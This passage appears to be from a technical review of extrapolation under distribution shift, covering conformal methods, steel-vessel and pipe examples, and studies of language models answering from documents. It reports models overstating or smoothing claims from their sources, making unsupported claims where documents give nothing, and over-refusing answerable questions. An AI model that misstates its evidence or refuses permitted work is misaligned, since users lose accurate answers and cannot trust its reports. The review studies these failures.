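
### Predictions beyond the calibration data

Conformal prediction does not control how a model behaves outside the support of its calibration data, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes. The benchmark of Lawal and colleagues shows the practical effect. The figures below are averages over its data sets, with a target of 95 per cent. Width is a share of the full range of outcomes:

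| Method | Coverage, no shift | Coverage, mild shift | Coverage, severe shift | Width, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
| CQR | 96% | 91% | 56% | 31% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |
| Weighted CQR, finite intervals only | 96% | 95% | 88% | 36% |

Under severe shift, weighted CQR gave no finite interval for 85 per cent of cases. Its 88 per cent result looks the best, but it is an average over only the four data sets where the method gave any finite intervals.

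The conformal Gaussian process had higher coverage than the first two methods because its intervals were much wider. Its results also depended heavily on the choice of kernel. When Lawal and colleagues chose the kernel by its performance on familiar data instead of using the default, coverage under severe shift fell from 100 to 54 per cent for ship engines but rose from 25 to 72 per cent for buildings. Performance on familiar data was therefore not a reliable guide to which kernel would work under shift.

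#### Intervals that grow with distance

*Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (Chen and Ferson, 2026) presents a method that widens prediction intervals as the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the training data increases. The method fits upper and lower limits to how errors vary with distance. It uses the midpoint of those limits within the training range and the upper limit beyond that range.

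In their main comparison on eight data sets, the resulting bounds contained every outcome, inside and outside the training range. The cost was width. The figures below compare the average gap between the upper and lower bounds with the range that contains the middle 90 per cent of outcomes:

| Data set | Gap inside the data | Gap outside the data |
|---|---|---|
| Yacht hulls | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Concrete | 2.5 | 13.0 |
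| Power plant | 65 | 75 |
| Ship engines | 235 | 242 |

Bounds 13 times as wide as nearly the whole range of concrete strengths would not help an engineer choose a mix. The bounds for the last two data sets are uninformative even in familiar conditions. Chen and Ferson also tested a simpler method that combines many versions of a neural network. It covered 99 per cent of the concrete outcomes outside the data, so the new method's perfect coverage is a small gain there. The upper limit is a curve fitted to known errors, so beyond the data it is also an extrapolation.

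#### Calibrating on earlier extrapolations

Another approach is to measure how well the model has extrapolated before. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) does this for formulas that predict a language model's error from the computing power and data used to train it. It calibrates on predictions made beyond earlier, smaller ranges of data, along the same axis as the new prediction.

For steel, an engineer could fit the model to data at fluences up to 2, predict the shifts at 3 and 4, and use those errors to set the interval at 8. This tests extrapolation directly, whereas ordinary calibration errors come from within the range of the data. But the method assumes that the next extrapolation will be about as difficult as the earlier ones. Curves A and B pass through the same points up to 4, and a straight line fitted to the points at 1 and 2 predicts the shifts at 3 and 4 perfectly. The calibration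 errors would be zero, so the interval at 8 would have zero width and miss curve B by 42 °C.

### Learning from new outcomes

If outcomes keep arriving, the interval can adjust to them. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update the permitted miss rate after each prediction. For a 90 per cent target, the rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (0.10 − eₜ)

where eₜ is 1 if the last interval missed the outcome and 0 if it did not. A lower α gives a wider interval. With γ = 0.005, the value they used, a miss lowers α by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss, which is the balance that 90 per cent coverage requires.

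In a test on daily stock prices, the adaptive intervals kept coverage close to 90 per cent over time, while intervals with a fixed α strayed far from it for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Nothing in the method requires exchangeability or an unchanged P(y|x). For any sequence of outcomes, the difference between the average miss rate after T predictions and the 10 per cent target is at most

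(0.90 + γ) / (γT)

With γ = 0.005, this bound is 181/T, so it takes 3,620 outcomes to guarantee that average coverage is within 5 percentage points of the target. That is more than the 2,048 entries in the steel surveillance database. Raising γ to 0.05 reduces the number to 380, but each miss then lowers α by 4.5 percentage points, so the interval width can change sharply. These are worst-case figures, and coverage may settle sooner. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a later method that adapts to the size of the shift, so the user does not need to know it in advance.

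The guarantee holds partly because the interval can become infinite. Starting from α = 0.10, 23 misses in a row push α below zero, and the next interval includes every possible value. This restores the long-run average coverage but does not correct the 23 predictions that were wrong.

#### When outcomes arrive late

The method needs the outcome of one prediction before it can adjust the next. El Halabi and Brandt (2026) studied the effect of late outcomes in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*. If each outcome arrives five steps after its prediction, the update splits into five separate sequences. The sixth adjustment uses only the first outcome, the seventh uses only the second, and so on. Each sequence is adjusted using only its own errors, so the guaranteed limit on the coverage error is five times as large. With a delay of ten steps and γ = 0.005, guaranteeing coverage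 within 5 percentage points would take 36,200 predictions.

The effect of a delay depends on how long errors stay similar. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.95, the correlation falls to 0.60 after ten steps and 0.13 after 40. In simulations with this kind of dependence, El Halabi and Brandt found that the ratio of the delay to the time errors stay correlated explained the quality of the intervals well. The ratio explained overall quality less well when the spread of the errors changed over time or the process switched between states. Late outcomes can also make the adjustment overshoot, according to *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026), because the model issues several more predictions before the effect of a change is visible.

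Predictions about ageing materials are among the slowest to check. EPRI's high-fluence capsules need about ten years in a reactor, so a vessel model could not be updated with their results for at least that long. Combining surveillance results from many plants would provide outcomes more often. But most would come from lower fluences than an 80-year vessel will reach, so average coverage could meet the 90 per cent target while the intervals at high fluence remained too narrow.

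## Language models that answer from documents

Engineers can also ask a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, about a material. These models learned to produce text from a very large collection of writing. The earlier checks are hard to apply to them. Range limits and neighbour distances compare a new case with the training data, but developers often do not disclose that data, and there is too much of it for anyone to read. A question in ordinary words also has no fixed list of inputs, unlike the steel model with its nine columns. Conformal prediction would need a set of similar questions with known answers, which rarely exists for 50-year predictions.

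Researchers can probe a model's knowledge by asking it about things that do not exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) presents evidence that a model's behaviour on invented concepts reliably predicts its behaviour on rare real ones. Such questions can show that a model tends to answer without the relevant knowledge, but not whether it has any knowledge of a particular grade of pipe.

The evidence relevant to a decision is often a much smaller set than the training data. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds a few documents related to the question and gives them to the model. If those documents are two test reports, an engineer can check whether they cover the conditions in the question, regardless of what the model learned in training.

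Training still matters because the model can fill gaps in the documents with what it learned. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, asked two small models three-part questions and supplied material that often covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71 per cent of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90 per cent. The rates fell to 0 and 6 per cent when Mohammadi added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to point out any part it did not cover. The test had only 30 cases, but the instruction is easy to add.

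### Comparing conditions step by step

Suppose a laboratory report describes pressure tests on polyethylene pipes at 60 to 80 °C, the longest of which lasted one year. An engineer asks whether the pipe can carry chlorinated drinking water at 40 °C for 50 years. The check has four steps:

1. List the conditions in the question, including important ones that it leaves out.
2. List the tested conditions in each document, with the passage that gives each value.
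3. Convert the values to the same units and compare them.
4. Report every condition that the documents do not cover.

| Condition | Question | Report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | polyethylene | polyethylene | match |
| Temperature | 40 °C | 60 to 80 °C | 20 °C below the coolest test |
| Time | 50 years (438,000 hours) | 8,760 hours | 50 times the longest test |
| Liquid | chlorinated water | not stated | unknown |
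| Stress | not stated | 4 to 6 MPa | ask the engineer |

A language model can do the first two steps, and an ordinary program can do the comparison. Units need care because reports use different ones. For example, 140 °F is 60 °C, and a neutron fluence of 8 × 10²³ per square metre is 8 × 10¹⁹ per square centimetre. A program that compared the fluence numbers without converting units would put the same vessel 10,000 times outside the data.

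A missing value in an answer should count as a gap. *MagTrace* (2026), a project that uses AI to trace findings about magnetic materials through the scientific literature, reports that its scoring program skipped the temperature check when an answer gave no temperature. Only one of the three systems it compared had to give a temperature, so the other two could only gain by omitting it.

The program should also compare the question with each document separately. If one report covers 40 °C for 1,000 hours and another covers 80 °C for a year, both 40 °C and a year appear in the documents, but neither report covers a pipe held at 40 °C for a year. The same problem arises with the vessel whose flux and fluence each appear in the data but rarely together.

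#### Gaps that a standard permits

Nobody tested the pipe at 40 °C or for 50 years, but ISO 9080 permits some extrapolation of this kind. For polyethylene, the 2003 time factor is 50 for a test 40 °C above the service temperature but only 6 for one 20 °C above, so the result depends on which temperature the year-long tests used:

| Gap | Treatment under ISO 9080 |
|---|---|
| From one year at 80 °C to 50 years at 40 °C | permitted |
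| From one year at 60 °C to 50 years at 40 °C | not permitted, because the limit is 6 years |
| No tests at 20 or 23 °C | not permitted, because the 2012 edition requires one of these temperatures |
| Chlorine in the water | not addressed by the time factors |

Even the first gap is only just within the limit, because the standard averages the five longest results. If those five pipes lasted 7,000, 7,500, 8,000, 8,500 and 8,760 hours at 80 °C, the limit for service at 40 °C is about 45 years.

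From a good answer, the engineer would therefore learn that the report contains no test at 40 °C, that the time factor might allow 45 to 50 years if the long tests ran at 80 °C, and that the missing test at 20 or 23 °C prevents a full assessment under the current edition. The answer should describe a permitted gap as "untested but allowed", because "covered" would hide the assumption that the plastic ages in the same way at both temperatures.

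### Summaries that lose the conditions

The second step can fail if the model, or an earlier summary it relies on, drops the test conditions. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a result: applying it to a whole group instead of the people studied, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation.

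In one example, a study found that two weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. The summary by Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" and omitted the doses and the period. A similar summary of the pipe report might turn "lasted a year at 80 °C" into "withstands high temperatures".

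The models summarised 100 medical abstracts, and the figures below are the shares of summaries with at least one broad conclusion. Only 20 per cent of the abstracts had one. The accuracy request was an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

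Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee do not know why. They also compared three kinds of model's summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

These figures measure a change in wording, which is not always an error. A switch to the present tense counts even if the finding holds generally, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader statement. The measure is still useful for engineering decisions, because a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell which conditions the researchers tested.

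A later survey, *Generics in science communication* (2026), suggests one possible cause. It found that language models rated broad scientific statements without a number or limit more highly than experts or the public did.

#### Results for 2026 models

Newer models have replaced those in the 2025 study, but the problem remains. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. For each main conclusion, one program collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for limits and contrary results. A language model then scored how far the conclusion overstated the evidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5. A score of 3 or more meant the conclusion was materially misleading.

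On one set of research questions, 27 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with about half of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93 per cent of Gemini Deep Research's. Common faults included removing the conditions under which a result held and combining separate findings into an untested conclusion. Claude did best in the 2025 study but worse than the GPT-5.6 models here. The tasks differ, but the older ranking is not a sound basis for choosing a current model.

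One reason for the overstatement is that the systems rarely read what they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19 per cent of its cited documents and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2 per cent. For the rest, they relied mostly on short extracts from search results, which can easily omit a test temperature. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore supplied the full documents, instructions to match each conclusion to the evidence, or both. These are the shares of conclusions that scored 3 or more:

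| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The two changes together removed more than half of the misleading conclusions. A human reviewer who checked a sample of the scores of 3 or more agreed with only 62 per cent of them, so the true rates may be lower than those in the table. This should affect comparisons between rows less, because the same model scored every row.

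Language models sometimes overstate a source even after reading it. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test on medical questions, 114 of 639 answers (18 per cent) overstated a published review that the system had read. After telling models to use only the supplied material, Mohammadi found that the main remaining error was small changes of this kind. For example, the material stated that "most programmes" required an English score of 6.5, but a model answered that the required score was 6.5.

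Such changes are hard to count. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged an added or strengthened claim in 2 per cent of the covered parts of its own answers. When Mohammadi used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to judge the same answers, it flagged 17 per cent. Comparing extracted values is more reliable because a program can easily detect that "60 to 80 °C" is missing from an answer.

### Relevant documents that do not contain the answer

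A search system returns the documents closest to the question, even if none of them answers it. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a question about when the director of *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director and another mentions an award for the film. Both are relevant, but neither gives a date of birth. The pipe report is similar because it covers the right material but not the right temperature or time.

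*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the supplied text as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, which someone can judge without knowing the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly on 93 per cent of 115 examples that people had labelled. The examples came from general-knowledge questions, so this is weak evidence that the model would do as well on test reports, where the missing item may be a temperature in a table.

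The definition is also too loose for engineering. Under it, a brochure that promises 50 years of service supports a plausible answer, even if it reports no tests. A yes-or-no rating does not show which condition is missing. Comparing the conditions shows this, and also whether the source reports any tests.

Supplying documents made the 2024 models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84 per cent of questions without documents and 52 per cent with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100 to 19 per cent. Some of this change is desirable, because the documents often contained the answer. But when they did not, the models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. They also answered 35 to 62 per cent of these questions correctly, through guesses, knowledge from training or partial clues. A rule that blocks every answer without sufficient documents would therefore remove many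 correct ones. That loss is easier to accept for a question about a 50-year pipe than for one about a film, because nobody can quickly check whether a guess about the pipe was right.

Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Although told to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, the models answered between 40 and 99 per cent of such questions. They also refused up to 30 per cent of questions whose answers were in the documents.

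Checking whether the passages are sufficient before the model answers can work better. Chen and colleagues combined three scores: whether the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage contains an answer, and whether a small language model rates the passages as sufficient together. The combined score ranked a sufficient set of passages above an insufficient one 84 per cent of the time on average. Asking a leading commercial model directly gave the correct ranking 78 per cent of the time, and guessing would give it 50 per cent of the time.

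Simple word matching is much less useful. One test paired answerable questions with unanswerable ones and ranked them by the share of their words that appear in the passage. It ranked 99 per cent of pairs correctly when the unanswerable questions were unrelated to the passage, but only 57 per cent when they were about the same subject. A report on the right pipe at the wrong temperature is an example of the same-subject case.

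None of these checks detects a false value in a relevant document. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on passages where the researchers had replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one. Instructions to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. In the pipe report, a typo that turned 8,760 hours into 87,600 would make the gap in time look ten times smaller.

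### Tests of whether models decline to answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of abstention, contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 data sets. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false assumption, and others lack necessary details. The researchers created questions of this last kind by deleting the information before the final question in mathematics and science problems. A reply counts as abstention if it expresses uncertainty, points out the problem or answers only part of the question.

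No model did well across all the data sets, and larger versions of Llama abstained no more reliably than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained correctly 24 per cent less often, on average, than their originals. The reasoning models often invented the missing details. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models.

Those scores are now history, because they describe models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested eight newer models on 194 questions about Arctic research, where findings often depend on place and season. Each question had four possible answers and an option to abstain. In a second version, the researchers replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, so that abstaining became the only correct choice. These are the abstention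 rates for four of the models:

| Model | Correct answer present | Correct answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2% |

ChatGPT Astra shows that a current reasoning model can abstain often, but it abstained on most questions even when the correct answer was available. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never abstained, so it chose a wrong answer 98 per cent of the time when the correct one was removed. Across all eight models, removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. A high abstention rate therefore does not prove that a model has detected that the correct answer is missing.

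The Arctic test is limited as evidence about document-based answers because Wilcox and colleagues supplied no documents, so the models had to rely on training. Also, a language model wrote the questions, and no expert in the field checked them. *AusClinBench* (2026) supports the same conclusion on a much smaller scale. It included five immunisation questions on which Australian guidelines give no instruction because the evidence is insufficient. Models without access to the guidelines gave an instruction in 115 of 140 answers.

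Models can also abstain too often. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, abstained on 26 per cent of the questions it had enough information to answer. A test for engineering use should therefore include questions that the documents answer fully, partly and not at all. For the pipe, reporting the results at 60 and 80 °C and identifying the missing conditions is more helpful than refusing the whole question.

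### The model's stated confidence

Users can also ask a model how confident it is. Its stated confidence may be high because the documents contain the answer or because the model saw similar statements in training. For example, a model might report 90 per cent confidence that the polyethylene pipe will last 50 years because manufacturers often design such pipes to last that long. That figure could be reasonable, but it would not show that the supplied report supports the answer.

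Confidence can be more useful when combined with a separate check of the documents. Joren and colleagues asked commercial models for their two most likely answers and the probability of each. For open models, they sampled 20 answers and repeatedly asked the model whether each was correct. They then used confidence and a yes-or-no rating of the documents to predict which answers were wrong, and withheld those most likely to be wrong. On one set of questions, when Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70 per cent of them, adding the rating improved the accuracy of its answers by more than 5 per cent compared with using confidence alone. The rating gave no improvement for another model on harder questions, most of which that model got wrong.

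Signals from a model's answer are weakest when the facts were not in its training data. Chen and colleagues tested this with invented news stories. Four methods that used the generated answer ranked sufficient documents above insufficient ones only 50 to 52 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. The combined score based on the question and documents alone did so 77 per cent of the time. An unpublished test report is also absent from the training data, so an engineer has good reason to check the report itself.

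Telling a model to answer only above a stated confidence level does not reliably work either. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) found that changing the threshold had little effect on how often models abstained, even for two models that seemed able to apply a probability in a separate test. An extra instruction made the models abstain more often but did not make them follow the threshold. The study tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on short factual questions, and larger models may do better.

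The wording of the conversation can matter more than the evidence. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports that a confident earlier reply reduced abstention by 32 percentage points in Gemma, although the documents were unchanged and did not settle the question. When the user instead insisted on a claim, abstention rose by 41 points in another model, gpt-oss. Part of that rise may have occurred because the user asked the model to confirm something the evidence could not.

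The reasoning that some models write before answering can contain doubts that the final answer omits. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally registered whether a problem was solvable but often did not express it. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of doubt in the reasoning than in the answers, but counting those doubts as abstention produced more false alarms because some models routinely express doubt about their own work.

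A more direct way to check whether an answer depends on the documents is to ask the question again without them. Two of the five methods in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* include such a second run. If the model gives the same 50-year answer with the same confidence without the pipe report, the report probably contributed little. If the answer changes, the engineer still has to compare the tested temperatures and times with those in the question, because the model may have used the report but ignored its limits.

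## What checks on the inputs can and cannot guarantee

Range limits, distances and comparisons with documents all check whether a new case's conditions resemble those in the data. None of them uses the new case's outcome, because nobody knows it yet, and this limits what even a well-designed check can establish.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

The limit follows from a short argument:

1. Suppose two worlds have identical training data and identical inputs for the new cases, but the new cases turn out differently.
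2. A check on the inputs depends only on the training data and the new inputs.
3. The check therefore gives the same result in both worlds. If it involves chance, it gives a warning with the same probability in both.
4. A prediction that is right in one world is wrong in the other, and the check cannot show which world is the real one.

Signals from the model have the same limit, because a model trained on the same data makes the same predictions in both worlds.

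Suppose that in one world the steel follows curve A from the earlier example, so its shift at a fluence of 8 × 10¹⁹ is 96 °C. In a second world, it matches curve A up to 4 × 10¹⁹ and then climbs to 138 °C at 8 × 10¹⁹. Any single prediction for that fluence is wrong by at least 21 °C in one of the two worlds. A range limit would give a useful warning in both, but the warning would not show whether 96 °C is right. If the two worlds differed at a fluence within the limit, the range limit would give no warning in either.

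In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) compare two worlds in a proof about models that answer yes or no. In the first, the new cases have the same inputs and follow the same rule as the old ones. In the second, the inputs are also the same, but every new answer is reversed. An algorithm that must accept familiar inputs will accept both sets, so if it is right 98 per cent of the time in the first world, it is wrong 98 per cent of the time in the second. They call the example contrived, but less extreme changes have the same effect on a smaller scale.

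### Changes that the inputs do not show

Concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, is the clearest case. It often comes from a variable that nobody recorded. If u is that variable, the relation between the recorded inputs x and the outcome y is an average over its values:

P(y|x) = sum over u of P(y|x, u) × P(u|x)

The physical law P(y|x, u), where x is the recorded inputs, u an unrecorded variable and y the outcome, can stay the same while P(y|x) changes because some values of u have become more common. In an invented example, steels with the same recorded composition and dose have a temperature shift of 60 °C after one heat treatment and 100 °C after another. If 90 per cent of the training samples had the first treatment, their average shift is 64 °C. If 90 per cent of the new vessels had the second, their average is 96 °C. Recording the treatment would turn this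 concept shift into a covariate shift, which a check on the inputs can detect.

The Swedish reactor Barsebäck 2 may be a real example. After it closed, researchers tested two of its vessel welds at a quarter of the wall's depth. The shift in one agreed with the prediction from surveillance data, but the prediction for the other was about 40 °C too high. The researchers attributed the difference to variations in heat treatment after welding.

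#### Mechanisms that begin late

When a mechanism begins late, the inputs do change, so a check can warn that the fluence is higher than any in the data. But the data don't show what will happen at that fluence. Similarly, pipe tests show the knee only if some pipes fail after it.

How much the data reveal depends on where the mechanism begins. Suppose it adds 10 °C for each 10¹⁹ of fluence beyond its starting point, the data stop at 4 × 10¹⁹, and each measurement has an error of about 10 °C:

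| Mechanism begins at (10¹⁹) | Extra shift at 4 | Samples needed at 4 for the effect to be twice its standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 °C | 4 |
| 3.8 | 2 °C | 100 |
| 4 or later | none | no number is enough |

Vessel steel also has a mechanism that takes effect late, the formation of manganese, nickel and silicon precipitates (clusters). Jacobs and colleagues attribute the rise in their networks' predictions at high fluence to these precipitates. The size of the precipitates' effect after 80 years at a power plant's low flux is uncertain, because few samples come from those conditions.

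### The Zion vessel

Even when the steel itself can be tested, an unrecorded variable can be hard to identify. Unit 1 of the Zion plant in Illinois entered service in 1973 and closed in 1998. Sokolov and Stoller (2025), in *Analysis of Attenuation Data from the Decommissioned Zion Unit 1*, tested a weld from its 22 cm thick vessel wall. The fluence was 0.75 × 10¹⁹ at the inner surface, well within the range of the surveillance data, and about 80 per cent lower three quarters of the way through. The shift at that depth should be a little over half the shift at the surface, according to the NRC's 1988 formula.

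Sokolov and Stoller broke notched bars from successive layers of the weld. The transition temperature stayed flat or rose slightly until about three quarters of the way through, with its highest value at about 30 per cent of the depth, rather than falling with depth as expected. This matters for safety because engineers assess cracks that reach a quarter of the way into the wall, where they expect less embrittlement than at the surface.

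Local composition did not explain the result. The copper content was lower between about a quarter and half of the depth, which should have made the shift smaller where it seemed largest. A simulation of the damage to the steel broadly matched the industry's formulas, but neither matched the measurements.

The remaining possible explanation was the steel's original condition. Calculating the shift requires the transition temperature before service, which nobody had measured in this weld. Sokolov and Stoller first estimated it from a spare surveillance weld made with the same wire and heat treatment but a different batch of welding flux (unrelated to neutron flux). With this estimate, the shift still peaked at about 30 per cent of the depth.

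Sokolov and Stoller then heated leftover irradiated bars to 500 °C for ten hours, which should remove the radiation damage, and tested them again. The estimated original temperatures varied through the wall about as much as in an unirradiated weld of the same type from the Midland vessel, where they differed by more than 40 °C. When the researchers subtracted the new estimates, the shifts agreed reasonably well with the E900 formula.

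Uneven original properties are therefore the best available explanation for Zion, but the evidence is indirect and depends on the assumption that heating returned the steel to its original state. The researchers also tried this method only after the first estimate failed to produce the expected trend, so the agreement is less convincing than a successful prediction would be. The study does not explain why the original properties vary so irregularly.

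Results from other retired vessels have also departed from the expected trend. In a weld from the German plant at Greifswald, copper and phosphorus fell by half about a quarter of the way through the wall. The transition temperature was about 75 °C near the inner surface, 35 °C at a quarter of the depth and 125 °C further in. A database with one average composition for the whole weld would not show this variation. Sokolov and Stoller consider the evidence from such studies largely inconclusive and list composition, heat treatment, welding procedure and unexplained outliers as possible causes.

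### What theory can promise

If the rule linking inputs to outcomes stays fixed, an algorithm can guarantee few errors on new inputs by declining to answer some of them. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues proved this for learning with abstention in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), and Klivans and colleagues developed a related approach, testable learning. In both, the algorithm receives old cases with their outcomes and a batch of new inputs without them.

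| | Learning with abstention | Testable learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rule behind the outcomes | fixed, and from a known class of rules | the same, or one rule in the class does well on both old and new cases |
| Old inputs | any distribution | usually a known, regular distribution, such as a bell curve |
| New inputs | anything, even inputs chosen by an adversary | any distribution |
| What the algorithm may refuse | individual cases | the whole batch |
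| Promise about errors | few new cases are both answered and wrong | few errors if it accepts the batch |
| Promise about refusals | few refusals among cases like the old ones | it accepts if old and new inputs have the same distribution |

Both sets of promises hold with high probability, not certainty.

#### Refusing individual cases

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm resembles the comparison of curves A and B. It chooses a rule that fits the old cases. It then searches the class for another rule that also fits them but disagrees with the first on many new cases, and refuses to predict the cases where the two differ. It repeats the search until no such rule disagrees with the first on more than a chosen share of the batch.

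Suppose steel fails a requirement once its fluence passes an unknown threshold, and every old sample had a fluence of at most 4 and passed. The data fit both "always passes" and "fails above 5", but these rules disagree at a fluence of 8. If a tenth of the new cases have that fluence, the algorithm makes no prediction for them.

The true rule also fits the old cases. If the algorithm's answers were wrong for more than the chosen share of the batch, the true rule would differ from them on too many cases, and the search would have continued. This reasoning works only if the true rule is in the class and has not changed. Goldwasser and colleagues state that they do not address a changed rule.

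The guarantee applies to the batch as a whole. If the permitted share is 1 per cent and only one case in 1,000 has a fluence of 8, the algorithm could stop without refusing that case. This is a serious weakness for the owner of an unusual vessel.

The guarantee can also require a lot of data. For a linear yes-or-no rule with nine inputs, the published formula gives a requirement of about 440,000 labelled cases, and as many new inputs, to keep errors below 10 per cent and refusals of familiar cases below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That is more than 200 times the size of the surveillance database. It is a worst-case figure, though, and the algorithm may do better in practice.

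The algorithm also has no fixed limit on how many new cases it refuses. If the old and new inputs do not overlap, it may refuse every new case.

#### Accepting or refusing a batch

One method of testable learning takes a batch of new cases and calculates the average of each input, of its square, and of products of several inputs. It rejects the batch if these averages differ too much from those expected for the old inputs. With nine inputs and products of up to four factors, there are 714 averages to compare. If they match, any two simple polynomial curves that are close on the old inputs are also close on the new ones, so a curve that fits the old cases should fit the new cases too.

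Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended the approach to numerical predictions, which a steel model needs. If the algorithm accepts the batch, its typical error is at most

best error on old cases + best combined error on old and new cases + a small allowance

The second term is the smallest sum of errors on the old and new cases that any single model in the class can achieve. Suppose the best model for old steel has an error of 12 °C, and the model with the smallest sum has errors of 15 °C on old steel and 25 °C on new steel. The limit is then 12 + 15 + 25 = 52 °C, plus the allowance. But nobody can calculate the 25 °C without outcomes from the new steel, so the method cannot reveal a concept shift.

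*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proved that, for yes-or-no rules, refusing whole batches and judging each case are computationally equivalent tasks if the old inputs may have any distribution. When an algorithm refuses a batch, it has found some difference between the old and new inputs. The paper's method uses such differences to divide the inputs into regions and refuses only those where nearly all the cases are new.

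Without assumptions about the old inputs, both tasks are therefore believed to take a computer too long, even with linear rules. This problem disappears for linear rules if the algorithm can request labels for inputs of its choice before it receives the new cases. For materials, this would mean choosing which extra samples to test.

### When unfamiliar cases cannot be detected

Out-of-distribution detection is harder because the detector learns only from familiar cases, with no batch of new inputs to compare them with. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues call detection learnable if, for every kind of unfamiliar data under consideration, the detector's error approaches the lowest its class of rules allows as the number of familiar cases grows.

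Detection is unlearnable if familiar and unfamiliar cases overlap and the rules available to the detector include ones that would handle either group perfectly by itself. For example, suppose an input is equally common in both groups. The detector should accept it if 1 per cent of arriving cases are unfamiliar, but flag it if 90 per cent are. The training data do not show which percentage applies, so no detector trained on them can make the best choice in both situations.

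Detection can also be unlearnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for classes of detection rules with limited flexibility, provided that at least one rule flags each possible input and there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. For standard neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the set of possible inputs is finite. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), reaches similar conclusions for AUROC, the ranking measure described earlier. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

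These results allow for a very broad range of unfamiliar data, and detection can become possible when that range is narrower. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that it is possible when a known minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. The detector can accept every input that is closer than that distance to a training case and reject the rest. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it recognises more of the familiar ones as the training data grow.

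This supports using nearest-neighbour distance as a warning, but only where there is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Photographs of plants and handwritten digits may have one. Fluence increases continuously, so there is no obvious gap between familiar and unfamiliar vessels.

### Physical knowledge as a reason to extrapolate

Engineers can draw on knowledge that the data don't contain. Extrapolation needs some assumption from outside the data, and a well-tested physical law is a better basis for one than mathematical convenience. Engelke and colleagues cite studies in which physical models predicted record-breaking weather events better than AI models did.

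Some statistical assumptions support predictions only slightly beyond the recorded inputs. One is that random variation affects the input before the material responds. If samples recorded at a fluence of 4 actually received between 3.5 and 4.5, the scatter in their results contains information about the response up to 4.5, but none about the response at 8.

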